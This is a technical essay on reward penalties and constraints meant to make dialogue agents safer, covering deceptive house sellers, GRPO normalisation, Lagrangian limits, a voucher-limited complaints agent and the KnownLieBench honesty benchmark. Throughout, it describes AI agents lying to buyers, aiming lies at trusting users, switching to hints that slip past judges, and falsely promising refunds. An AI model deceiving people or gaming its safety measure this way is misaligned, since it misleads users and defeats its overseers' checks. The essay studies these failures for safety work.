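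A turn-level penalty needs an accurate estimate of the buyer's beliefs after every message, whereas a penalty on the total change over the conversation needs only the first and last estimates. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a seller truthfully tells a buyer that the house is big, has no garage and is in a quiet neighbourhood. The estimated belief in a garage correctly disappears, but so does the correct belief in a backyard, which the seller hadn't mentioned. The error therefore stays at 2, and a turn-level penalty would have given this honest message no credit. By the end of the conversation, the estimates are all correct and the total change is a clear improvement.

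A one-sided measure lacks this property. If the designer counts only increases in the total from start to end, the lying seller gets no penalty, because the error is 1.5 at both points. Counting increases turn by turn catches this lie, but a seller who says in one message that the house is large and has a garage would still get no penalty. So the measure has to count increases separately for each fact. The designer must also decide how to treat lies that the seller later corrects. If every increase counts, the penalty applies whether or not the seller corrects the lie, so the seller has no reason to correct it. If only each fact's final error counts, the seller can lie without penalty as long as it corrects the lie before the conversation ends.

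Dividing by the number of turns also weakens the penalty in longer conversations. A lie that adds 0.4 to the buyer's error adds 0.1 to the penalty, before weighting, in a four-turn conversation, 0.04 in ten turns and 0.02 in twenty. With the signed measure, the weight above which the admission scores higher than the lie therefore rises from 1.5 to 3.75 and 7.5. A weight of 3 makes the seller honest in four turns but dishonest in ten or twenty, even though the lie leaves the buyer equally wrong about the garage.

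The one-sided version also gives a lying seller a reason to keep talking. At a weight of 3, lying in a four-turn conversation earns $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, less than the 0.6 for evading. If the seller can add six turns of small talk without losing the viewing, the lie earns $0.8 - 0.12 = 0.68$ and becomes the best answer again. Not dividing by the number of turns fixes both problems. The signed total is bounded without the division, since the buyer's error can never rise by more than the number of facts, however long the conversation lasts.

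### What training did to the sellers

Abdulhai and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate dialogues, then applied reinforcement learning. They used about 9,700 dialogue pairs for training and 2,400 for testing. In the table, REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no further training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
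| Supervised training | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO on task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO on misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO on both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE on misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO on misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper tests all three designs only with KTO. Training on the misalignment penalty alone gave nearly the same result as training on the penalty and the task reward together. This could mean that the two goals don't conflict in this task, or that the penalty outweighed the task reward. It is hard to tell which, because the training settings list no penalty weight. The best result, PPO's 0.11, comes from training on the penalty alone. The paper's method section describes PPO as combining the task reward with the penalty, but the paper reports no results for such an agent.

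The seller trained only on the task reward didn't get better at the task. Its reward was 0.40, compared with 0.52 after supervised training. Its misalignment rose from 0.37 to 0.44, but since the training didn't improve its reward, this is weak evidence about whether successful training on a task reward makes an agent deceptive.

Abdulhai and colleagues say that PPO reduced deception "without significant sacrifice to task performance", but the task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40, about a quarter. The standard deviations are mostly around 0.2 for both measures, so individual conversations overlap considerably. But if those figures describe variation among the 2,400 held-out dialogues, the standard error of each average is only about 0.005, and the fall is far too large to be sampling noise. The paper doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. Buyers agreed in only 19% of the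 dialogues generated for this task, while the average reward was 0.53, so the reward must measure something other than the share of buyers who agree to a viewing. The fall therefore can't be read as 13 fewer viewings per hundred dialogues.

The loss seems to come from something in the shared training setup, and probably not from honesty. All five agents trained by reinforcement learning ended between 0.39 and 0.41, including the one rewarded only for the task. Without a well-trained task-only seller for comparison, the experiment can't measure how much honesty lowers the reward.

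The headline 77.6% reduction in deception is the fall from 0.49 to 0.11. These scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, while the raw scores for the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the conversion was linear between those limits, a score of 0.67 means that the buyer's error didn't change. The untrained model's 0.49 then corresponds to about −0.27 and PPO's 0.11 to about −0.84. Buyers would therefore have ended up better informed than they began even with the untrained model, and better informed still with PPO. The improvement could then come from sellers volunteering more facts as well as telling fewer lies. A percentage reduction would also have no clear meaning, because the zero on the new scale is arbitrary.

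The conversion also changes the penalty weight needed. Shrinking a range of 1.5 to a range of 1 makes every difference between two conversations a third smaller, so if a weight of 1.5 was enough on the raw scale, the converted scale would need 2.25.

Supervised training on filtered dialogues, which uses no penalty weight or reinforcement learning, achieved higher task reward and lower misalignment than all three KTO versions. Filtering isn't always reliable, since Williams and colleagues found that subtle manipulation got past their judge models, but a penalty should at least outperform it to justify its use. Telling a model to be honest was less dependable. With that instruction, misalignment fell from 0.40 to 0.33 for Google's Gemma-2-27B but rose from 0.68 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

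### How GRPO changes the weight

With GRPO, the weight in the formula can differ from the weight that shapes the policy. The usual approach subtracts the penalty first and then normalises the total within each group of rollouts:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{(R_i - wC_i) - \text{mean}(R - wC)}{\text{std}(R - wC)}.$$

Suppose four rollouts all end in a viewing, two after a lie and two after an admission. Without a penalty, every advantage is zero. With the signed measure and a weight of 0.1, the scores are 1, 1, 1.02 and 1.02. Their standard deviation is 0.01, so the lies get an advantage of −1 and the admissions +1. A weight of 10 gives the same advantages. Whenever the task scores in a group are equal, the penalty alone determines the advantages, and any positive weight has the same effect. As a successful agent produces more groups like this, the penalty determines more of its training.

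The effect is easiest to calculate in groups of two, where the rollout with the higher score always gets +1 and the other −1. Suppose one seller lies and the other admits the truth, and the penalty weight is between 0 and 5.

| Outcome of the pair (invented) | Probability | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Both win a viewing | 0.4 | Admission |
| Only the liar wins one | 0.4 | Lie |
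| Only the honest seller wins one | 0.1 | Admission |
| Neither wins one | 0.1 | Admission |

The admission ranks higher 60% of the time, so training favours honesty even at a weight of 0.01, although under the reward formula lying should earn more reward than honesty at any weight below 1.5. Larger groups reduce this distortion because their task scores are less often all equal.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the rewards first preserves the chosen weights on the original scores, if one treats the normalisation statistics as constants. In a small group, the divisor is far from constant, which is why the pairs behave so differently.

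Because the reward and the penalty share a divisor, changing the weight of one term also alters how much the others contribute to the update, as *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. A different problem arises when the reward and the penalty nearly cancel. If the seller wins viewings mainly by lying, a large penalty weight can make the total scores almost equal, and dividing by their tiny spread then magnifies the remaining noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a cause of unstable training with several rewards.

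*GDPO* (2026) avoids the shared divisor by normalising each reward separately, as DuCA does for its sales agent. For a task reward and a penalty, this gives

$$\hat A_i = \hat A^{\text{task}}_i - w\,\hat A^{\text{safety}}_i,$$

which the method then rescales across the whole batch. In the invented pairs, the lie gets an average of $0.4 - 0.1 = +0.3$ from viewings and $-w$ from the penalty, so the admission wins above a weight of 0.3. The size of the weight matters again, but its units have changed. It now compares standard deviations rather than viewings and units of error.

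Olaleye and colleagues show that separate normalisation in effect divides each weight by the standard deviation of its own score. Under the invented seller's starting policy, the standard deviation is about 0.49 for viewings and 0.075 for the signed measure, so a weight of 1 after normalisation acts like a weight of about 6.5 on the original scores. This equivalent weight changes during training. Once the seller admits the truth 98% of the time, lies 1% of the time and evades 1% of the time, the safety scores vary so little that the same weight of 1 acts like a weight of about 23.

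Separate normalisation also keeps information that a sum discards. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO's advantage for a rollout depends on its separate rewards only through their weighted sum. At a weight of 5, a lie that wins a viewing and an admission that loses a viewing both score 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. If the designer meant that honesty is worth five viewings, this is correct, because the two conversations are equally good. If the designer meant something else by the weight, it may be a fault.

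Further processing can even reverse the penalty. Olaleye and colleagues' own method removes the correlation between rewards before adding them, so that rewards that rise and fall together aren't counted twice. With two rewards weighted 1 and 0.3, they prove that the lighter one gets a negative weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a maths experiment where the two rewards were nearly identical, training reduced the lighter reward, which was for correct formatting, from 0.67 to 0.13. A designer who gave honesty the lighter weight could therefore train against it in conversations where honesty and success go together.

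### Placing the penalty on particular turns

A safety problem may arise at only one or two points in a conversation. If each turn's penalty is the change it causes in the listener's error, the penalty falls on those points automatically, but computing it requires a list of facts and an estimate of the listener's beliefs. Many kinds of harm can't be measured this way, so other designs use different methods to decide which turns should count most.

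Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, give more weight to turns where the agent behaves inconsistently. Their method, TAD-Align, trains models that read both text and images to resist users who reveal a harmful aim gradually over several messages. A judge model scores each turn for helpfulness and for safety, where a higher score is safer. The method generates eight rollouts and calculates how much their safety scores vary at each turn $t$:

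$$U_t = \text{Var}_t \cdot e^{-\bar r_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}, \qquad R = \sum_t \alpha_t\big(0.1\, r^{\text{help}}_t + r^{\text{safe}}_t\big).$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average safety score at turn $t$. A turn gets a large weight $\alpha_t$ if some rollouts refuse a harmful request while others comply, especially if the average is low. Comparing rollouts is most informative at these turns. Helpfulness counts a tenth as much as safety throughout.

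How strongly this weighting favours the unstable turn depends on the judge's scale. Suppose one of the eight rollouts of a four-turn conversation gets the top safety score at turn 2 and the other seven get zero, while the scores at the other turns don't vary. On a scale from 0 to 1, turn 2 gets 27% of the weight, hardly more than the 25% it would get under equal weighting. On a scale from 0 to 10, it gets 88%. The formula therefore doesn't support Zhu, Chen and colleagues' argument that the weighting is robust to a judge's scoring habits because it relies on relative scores.

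TAD-Align also says that the exponential term deals with turns where the agent is consistently unsafe, but in the formula the exponential multiplies the variance. If all eight rollouts comply with a harmful request and get the same score, the variance is zero and the turn gets the smallest possible weight, the same as a turn where all eight are safe. GRPO couldn't learn much from such a turn anyway, since there is no safer rollout to compare with. An agent that always lies at turn 2 first needs another source of honest answers. TAD-Align provides one by training the model on about 500 examples, most of them refusals, before reinforcement learning begins.

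On two models with 7 billion parameters, TAD-Align reduced the success rate of attacks by more than 10% and improved both harmlessness and helpfulness. These gains come from the whole training recipe, which includes a new dataset and the refusal training, so they don't show how much the turn weights contributed.

A designer who knows in advance which situations are dangerous can apply the penalty only there. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, do this for emotional support. A small network learns to choose among ten counselling strategies, one of which is crisis intervention, for example by referring the person to a hotline. Its input includes a risk level that human experts assigned to the person's message. In high-risk states, the safety part of the reward is

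$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}} & \text{if } a \text{ is a safety strategy,} \\ -P_{\text{risk}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhong and colleagues set the bonus for intervening in a high-risk state, $r_{\text{safe}}$, to 4 and the penalty for failing to intervene, $P_{\text{risk}}$, to 1. Intervening in that state therefore scores 5 more than not intervening, and most of the difference comes from the bonus. The penalty for a crisis intervention when there is no risk is 2. This is larger than the penalty for a missed crisis, but only the difference between the options in a given state affects the agent's choice. If the same bonus applied in every state, the agent would learn to give a hotline number to users who express ordinary sadness.

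They also prove that if the agent chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, the probability of choosing the safe strategy approaches 1 as the penalty grows without limit. With a finite penalty, some risk remains. If crisis intervention's value exceeds that of each of the nine alternatives by 5, the agent still picks one of them about 6% of the time. Zhong and colleagues therefore present the proof as a motivation for the design rather than a guarantee.

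In their test, the network chose crisis intervention in 80.7% of 938 high-risk samples and 3% of normal cases. It gave crisis intervention the highest value in 90.8% of the high-risk samples. During training, the network continued to choose at random 10% of the time, which could explain most of the gap between 80.7% and 90.8% if the test did the same. In the other 9% of high-risk samples, the network gave another strategy a higher value even though its input labelled the person as high-risk.

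The network's choices then guided the training data for a language model that talks to the person. Without the safety reward, the share of high-risk cases that this model missed rose from 31% to 64%. Its score for effective strategies also rose, from 3.55 to 3.71 out of 5, so the safety reward may have slightly lowered this score. Removing the reward for matching strategies to problems also raised the share of missed cases, to 46%, so the missing safety signal alone doesn't explain the whole increase.

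Restricting a penalty to certain states lets a designer use a large weight without distorting the rest of the conversation, but behavior outside those states goes unpenalized. It can also encourage the agent to avoid those states. If the invented seller is penalized for misleading the buyer only after a direct question about the roof, it can learn to avoid the question by keeping the conversation on the garden.

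## Setting a limit on the safety measure

With a penalty weight, an agent learns to cause harm whenever the harm earns more reward than the penalty subtracts. Some designers prefer to cap harm instead. For example, they decide that at most 5% of the invented seller's conversations may contain a lie, and train the seller to win as many viewings as it can within that limit.

A cap is also easier to discuss than a weight, because a manager or regulator can have an opinion on whether a 5% cap is too high.

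### From a limit to a multiplier

The formal model is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a second score called the cost. For a dialogue agent, the cost can be the safety measure $C$. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \delta,$$

where $J_R$ is the average task reward over all conversations, $J_C$ the average cost and $\delta$ the limit. Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the limit has to become part of that number:

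$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - \delta\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

We can imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the multiplier $\lambda$ that makes $L$ smallest. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. If the policy keeps to the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the task reward. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

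Training alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier. In theory, this works if it makes no difference whether the policy or the multiplier is chosen first. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the order makes no difference for single replies under a KL penalty, provided that at least one policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit. No policy can meet this condition if the limit is zero and the measure can't be negative. The multiplier then rises after every round that contains any harm and never falls.

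At any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\delta$ is a constant, so the policy maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$. This is the familiar weighted sum with penalty weight $\lambda$, except that training chooses the weight. Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the best policy's average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so it is clear which way to adjust $\lambda$.

For the invented seller, the cost is 1 if the conversation contains a lie about the garage and 0 otherwise. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy changes with the multiplier as follows.

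| Multiplier (invented example) | Conversations with a lie | Chance of a viewing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 58% |

A limit of 5% therefore requires a multiplier of about 0.39, and a fixed weight of 0.39 would produce the same seller. But if lies start to win viewings 90% of the time instead of 80%, the seller with the fixed weight will lie in 12.5% of conversations. An adjustable multiplier would rise by 0.1 and bring the rate back to 5%.

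The usual adjustment after each round is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\bar C - \delta)\big),$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost in that round and $\alpha$ the step size. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms to avoid collisions, uses this rule with $\alpha = 0.05$. If the invented seller lies in 12% of conversations at a multiplier of 0.30, the new multiplier is $0.30 + 0.05 \times (0.12 - 0.05) = 0.3035$. With a limit of 5%, the multiplier can rise by as much as 0.0475 in a round where every conversation contains a lie, but it can fall by only 0.0025 in a round without any. A multiplier that overshoots can therefore stay too high for a long time.

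A limit on lying also permits lying up to that limit. Without the KL penalty, the seller that wins the most viewings under a 5% limit lies in exactly 5% of conversations and evades the question in the rest. No fixed weight on the safety penalty makes this seller uniquely optimal. At weights below 0.2 the optimal seller always lies, above 0.2 it never does, and at exactly 0.2 every mixture of lying and evading scores the same.

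### A limit needs a meaningful zero

Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023, applying this idea to language models one reply at a time. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) describe and criticise the method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Safe RLHF learns a reward model from raters' judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model from their judgements of harm. PPO then maximises the average reward while a multiplier holds the average cost under a limit.

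A limit requires a more accurate cost model than a penalty does. If every cost score is 0.1 too high, the best policy under a weighted sum stays the same, because every reply loses the same amount. But a limit of 0.05 may now be impossible to meet. Comparisons between replies can't correct this error, because a Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores.

Safe RLHF therefore also trains its cost model on replies that raters have labelled safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh these labels, because $k$ replies provide $k$ labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. Even when two replies are both harmless, the comparison raises the cost of the slightly worse one. They construct an example with five replies in which a reply labelled safe is scored as unsafe. They also found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. It gave one reply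 a score of 0.70, which counts as unsafe, even though the reply refused to help with social engineering and called it dangerous and unethical. Their own cost model learns only from labels and agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time.

### Vouchers for cold food

Gao and colleagues set a limit on whole conversations instead of single replies. Their agent handles complaints about food deliveries, such as late, damaged or incomplete orders. It can issue one voucher per conversation, and the limit is that at most 30% of conversations may include one. Their method, Cost-aware Multi-turn Policy Optimization (CMPO), calculates the advantage of turn $t$ in rollout $i$ as

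$$\hat A_{i,t} = \text{Norm}\big(R^{\text{outcome}}_i + R^{\text{turn}}_{i,t} - \lambda\, \mathbb{1}[\text{voucher at turn } t]\big),$$

where Norm subtracts the mean of all turns' rewards and divides by their standard deviation. The outcome reward is the simulated customer's final satisfaction. The turn reward comes from a judge model, which gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of several principles. They cover whether the reply suits this kind of customer, fits the stage of the conversation, is concise and factual, and follows the business rules.

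The penalty falls only on the turn that issues the voucher. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the agent offers a voucher and issues it in its next message, after the customer accepts. The offer is not penalised, although it made the voucher hard to avoid.

A plain multiplier update tends to overshoot, because the multiplier keeps rising until the voucher rate has already fallen to the limit. Gao and colleagues therefore use a PID controller, a common device in engineering that can, for instance, hold an oven at a set temperature. With $e_k = J_{C,k} - \delta$ as the error in round $k$, the update is

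$$\lambda_{k+1} = \text{clip}\Big(\lambda_k + K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1}),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\Big).$$

The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change. Suppose $K_P = 0.2$, $K_I = 0.07$ and $K_D = 0$, and the agent issues vouchers in 40% of conversations for two rounds, then in exactly 30%, the limit, in the third. Starting from zero, the multiplier rises to 0.027, then 0.061, then 0.075. It still rises in the third round because the accumulated error is still 0.2. As printed, the formula adds its terms to the old multiplier, so the $K_P$ term alone already amounts to the ordinary update. The $K_I$ term then keeps raising the multiplier until the agent's total undershoot equals its earlier total overshoot, which can itself cause swings.

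The controller brought the voucher rate close to the limit in training. The rate settled at about 28% with a limit of 30%, and at about 20% with a limit of 20%. Under the tighter limit, the agent began to issue more vouchers around step 60, and a second jump in the multiplier brought the rate back down.

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results with the harder of two mixes of customers. Satisfaction runs from 1 to 5.

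| Training of the 7B model | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.7% | 2.00 |
| Judge's turn scores only | 41.2% | 2.42 |
| CMPO without a cost term | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| CMPO with a fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Full CMPO | 30.8% | 2.74 |

With ordinary multiplier updates instead of the PID controller, the voucher rate was 34.5%.

Gao and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty isn't flexible enough, but they report only one and don't give its value. It was evidently larger than needed to meet the 30% limit. A smaller penalty would probably have produced a rate between 24.6% and 38.8%, and some penalty of that kind might have matched the full method. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the controller saves the designer from searching for a penalty weight, but it only weakly supports the claim that such a search would fail. The fixed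 penalty also stayed within the limit, which the full method narrowly missed.

It is also surprising that customers were happier with the limited agent than with the one that could issue vouchers freely. A limit rules out some policies and adds none, so it can't raise the best reward an agent could achieve. Training without the cost term may have stopped before reaching the best policy, or the difference may be due to chance. The researchers ran the test on 80 simulated customers three times. If those 240 conversations were independent, each voucher rate would have a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance could also explain part of the differences in voucher rates between versions.

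CMPO reached a satisfaction of 2.74, compared with 2.67 for GRPO with only the final score and 2.29 for token-level PPO. CMPO's lead over GRPO is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.10 across CMPO's three tests. CMPO also scored higher on the logic of the conversation, with 10.07 points out of 12 against 9.84 for PPO and 9.56 for GRPO. Without the judge's turn scores, CMPO fell to 9.56, the same as GRPO, so those scores probably explain its lead in conversational logic.

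With the easier mix of customers, the 7B agent issued vouchers in 34.6% of conversations, which was further above the limit. The limit applies to an average over the training conversations, and a different mix of customers can change that average. The simulated customer also changed, from Qwen2.5-32B in training to DeepSeek-V3.2 in testing. The 14B agent stayed under the limit with both mixes, at 27.5% and 28.7%, and its customers were more satisfied (3.05 and 3.21). It also solved more airline, retail and telecom tasks than an agent trained only by imitation, although those tests don't involve the voucher limit.

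The cost in these experiments is money. A limit on the average cost suits a budget, because money saved on one customer can pay for another's voucher. An average limit is less suitable for honesty, because being honest with one buyer doesn't compensate another for being misled.

A voucher limit also leaves other harms unpenalised. In one conversation that Gao and colleagues present as a success, a customer turns down a voucher and insists on a refund. The agent replies that it will start the refund process immediately, although under its instructions it can't process refunds and must never promise what it can't deliver. The judge gave the conversation full marks for logic, even though the scoring criteria forbid refund promises. We can't tell from one case whether the limit caused the false promise, but an agent can keep its voucher rate down by promising refunds.

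### Other ways to enforce a limit

CMPO normalises the voucher penalty together with the rewards, so the multiplier's effect depends on how much the rewards vary. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* normalises the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. Its costs are all yes-or-no, so each limit sets how often a cost may occur. Its weights always add up to one, so a limit that the agent keeps breaking can come to account for nearly all of the training signal.

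In its first test, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding lava and a low battery, with a 1% limit on the violation rate for each. With separate normalisation, the violation rates rose towards the limits as the multipliers fell. With joint normalisation, they stayed near zero even though the multipliers were small. The paper counts this against joint normalisation, because the agent made fewer violations than the limits allowed. If the violations were lies, a designer might well prefer that agent.

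The second test trains a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path. The table shows the results of GRPO training on real driving scenes.

| Training | Overall driving score | Stays on drivable ground |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 78.9% |
| Fixed weights, best of four versions | 0.623 | 76.5% |
| Zero reward after any serious violation | 0.612 | 80.0% |
| Limits, joint normalisation | 0.743 | 88.7% |
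| Limits, separate normalisation | 0.774 | 92.8% |

This is a better test of fixed weights than CMPO's because it includes two sets of weights, each with both kinds of normalisation. The limits clearly helped, but the agent didn't meet them. It stayed on drivable ground 92.8% of the time, below the required 99%. PPO with multipliers scored 0.737 on the same scenes and did slightly better than the new method on a harder synthetic set, so the advantage over fixed weights isn't specific to GRPO. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) has since applied the separately normalised version to language-model agents in clinical tasks.

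Pandit and colleagues drop the adjustable multiplier and use a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi) - \delta\big).$$

For the invented seller without a KL penalty, any $\lambda$ above 0.2 now leads to lies in exactly 5% of conversations, so the designer only has to choose a weight that is large enough. Pandit and colleagues prove that a weight of $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, keeps the average within $\epsilon$ of the limit if training finds the best policy. If the reward is at most 1, this guarantee requires a weight of 100 to keep the seller within one percentage point of its limit, even though any weight above 0.2 is enough.

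The penalty's main weakness is that it switches on and off based on an estimate of how often the seller lies. In a batch of 128 conversations, a 5% limit allows 6.4 lies. A seller that lies in exactly 5% of conversations exceeds this by chance in nearly half of its batches, and then every lie in the batch gets the full penalty. Human evaluators preferred Pandit and colleagues' model in about 60% of comparisons, but it also used the new cost model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the new penalty. Pandit and colleagues say that the limit holds on average and not for each reply, despite the word "certifiable" in their title.

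A gate does apply to each reply. Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, use the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} q^{6} s^{4} & \text{if every critical safety score is at least } 0.8, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is a score for quality and $s$ one for safety, both between 0 and 1. The critical scores cover problems such as hate and violent content. However good an unsafe reply is, it earns nothing. The reward trains a small controller that picks one of eleven ways to revise the prompt, while the language model itself stays the same. Orme and colleagues' main experiments don't test the gate separately from the rest of the reward.

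With a gate, a lie that the judge catches would earn the invented seller 0, compared with 0.6 for evading and 0.5 for admitting the truth. But a failed honest conversation also earns 0. If a buyer is certain to leave on hearing the truth or an evasion, lying can't lower the seller's reward, and it raises the average reward if the judge sometimes misses a lie. With ordinary buyers, lying earns more than evading once the judge misses more than three quarters of lies, because an undetected lie earns 0.8 and $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$.

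Gates also make learning harder. If every rollout in a group contains a violation, all of them score zero, so GRPO treats minor and serious violations the same. This probably explains why the gated reward did worse in the driving test than training with limits, or even imitation alone.

### Always the same 2% of buyers

The main objection to an average limit is that it doesn't take into account who is harmed. In the earlier invented case, a lie gains 0.3 with the 2% of buyers who are trusting and backfires with the rest, so a seller that can tell them apart lies only to the trusting ones, much as Williams and colleagues' agents learned to do. If the limit allows lies in 3% of conversations, this seller meets it by lying in only 2%, and the multiplier stays at zero. Training with the limit then produces the same seller as training without it, while a fixed penalty weight above 0.3 would have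 stopped the lies.

Lowering the limit to 1% would halve the number of lies, but the agent would still tell all of them to trusting buyers, because lying to those buyers produces the most viewings. A limit on average harm in effect concentrates the harm it permits on the people who are easiest to exploit.

A designer could instead limit the worst cases. *SafeDojo* computes cost from only the 16 riskiest moments of each movement, so a long stretch of safe motion can't average out a collision. The same approach would stop a dialogue agent from lowering the measured cost of a lie by adding small talk. But *SafeDojo* then averages this cost over rollouts, so many safe rollouts can still offset a few dangerous ones. To prevent this, a designer could limit the average cost among the worst 1% of conversations. With a yes-or-no cost, this only makes the overall limit stricter. For example, allowing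 lies in 3% of the worst 1% of conversations means allowing them in at most 0.03% of all conversations. A worst-case limit is more useful with a graded cost, because it can distinguish a few badly deceived buyers from many slightly misled ones.

Chittepu and colleagues mention two further replies, HC-RLHF and RAD. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the average cost is below the limit, which protects against a lucky sample. For example, a seller would have to get through 99 independent test conversations without lying before a designer could be 95% confident that its rate is below 3%. RAD restricts the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. Neither would detect the seller's targeting if the designer applied it to all buyers together, because with a yes-or-no cost, the rate of 2% determines the whole distribution, whichever buyers are deceived.

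A limit on each conversation would protect the trusting buyers, because honesty in other conversations couldn't offset a lie to one of them. Pandit and colleagues reject such a limit for individual replies because they expect training against the worst violation to be brittle. A designer could relax the limit by capping the share of conversations that exceed it, but that share is again an average over conversations.

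The most direct fix is to give each group of users its own limit and its own multiplier. With a separate 3% limit for trusting buyers, their multiplier would rise until the seller lied to no more than 3% of them. The designer has to know which groups matter, though, and the agent may find others to lie to. Separate limits also take a lot of data. A batch of 128 conversations contains only two or three trusting buyers, so a single lie puts that group's measured rate above 30%. Measuring a rate of 3% with a standard error of one point takes about 290 conversations with trusting buyers, or roughly 14,500 conversations with buyers in general. Simulated users make this easier, because the designer can generate as many trusting buyers as necessary.

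## Does a better score on the safety measure mean a safer agent?

Penalties and limits both act on a proxy for harm, and training can lower the proxy more than the harm itself. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, trained agents to reduce belief misalignment and then used the same measure to show that deception had fallen.

One reason to think a better score means a safer agent is that belief misalignment agreed well with people's judgements of deception. If a measure tracks what people mean by deception, the easiest way to lower it may be to deceive less. The argument against this is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less accurate once someone optimises for it. A measure that agrees with human ratings on ordinary dialogues may not agree with them on dialogues from an agent trained to score well. The survey *AI Deception* warns that models may learn to appear aligned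 instead of becoming aligned.

A falling score fits both views. In the earlier invented example, a seller switches from lies to hints, and the share of conversations that the judge flags falls from 10% to 2%, although the seller still misleads 20% of buyers. If the judge still caught half of the misleading conversations, the same fall would mean that the seller now misleads only 4% of buyers. Someone with the floor plan could tell the two cases apart by reading 200 unflagged conversations. On average, they would find about 37 misleading ones if the seller had switched to hints and about four if it had become more honest.

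### Checking what the agent knows

A false statement may be a mistake, so counting false statements is an imperfect way to measure lying. *KnownLieBench*, a set of customer-service tests introduced in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), reduces this problem by first checking what the agent knows. The agent reads the company's policy and the customer's record, then answers a neutral question about what the company owes the customer. The benchmark counts only conversations that follow a correct answer.

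The same model then serves a simulated customer under a private business incentive. In the refund cases, a note tells the agent that cash refunds count against its performance and to avoid issuing one by any means available. The note doesn't mention lying but strongly encourages it. For comparison, other versions tell the agent to follow the policy accurately or explicitly tell it to deceive.

The benchmark covers eight services, including refunds, rental deposits and debt collection. In 64 of its 112 cases the customer is entitled to what they ask for, and in the other 48 a refusal is correct. The customer can look up the policy. GPT-5.1 is the judge, and it must quote a false statement by the agent for a lie to count.

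Under the incentive, GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in slightly more than half of conversations. Without the incentive, none of the 16 models with reported figures lied more than 2.1% of the time. Ignorance therefore explains little of the difference, though the knowledge check covers only the entitlement, and an agent might admit that a refund is due and then invent a fee. Counting only lies in conversations where the agent never disclosed the entitlement lowers the average lying rate from 21.9% to 14.7%.

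### Training for honesty and for the company

The KnownLieBench paper also includes a training study, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, that uses two kinds of reward. The first depends on the agent's final action and can favour either giving customers what they are entitled to (the honest direction) or the outcome the company prefers (the business direction). The second is based on GPT-5.1's verdict on whether the agent lied and can favour either honest or deceptive conversations.

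The main experiments use DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates the conversations with the best scores. Both train on stored conversations, so neither is online reinforcement learning, in which the agent generates new conversations as it changes.

The table shows how often the agents lied under the business incentive, and how often lies succeeded when the agent had no such incentive. A lie succeeds if the customer doesn't notice it and, except in debt collection, leaves without what the company owes them.

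| Reward, direction and method | Conversations with a lie | Lies that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No training, first test | 51% | 48% |
| Final action, honest, SFT | 40% | 62% |
| Final action, honest, DPO | 45% | 16% |
| Final action, business, SFT | 52% | 62% |
| Final action, business, DPO | 50% | 43% |
| No training, second test | 47% | 41% |
| Judge's verdict, honest, SFT | 45% | 76% |
| Judge's verdict, honest, DPO | 46% | 35% |
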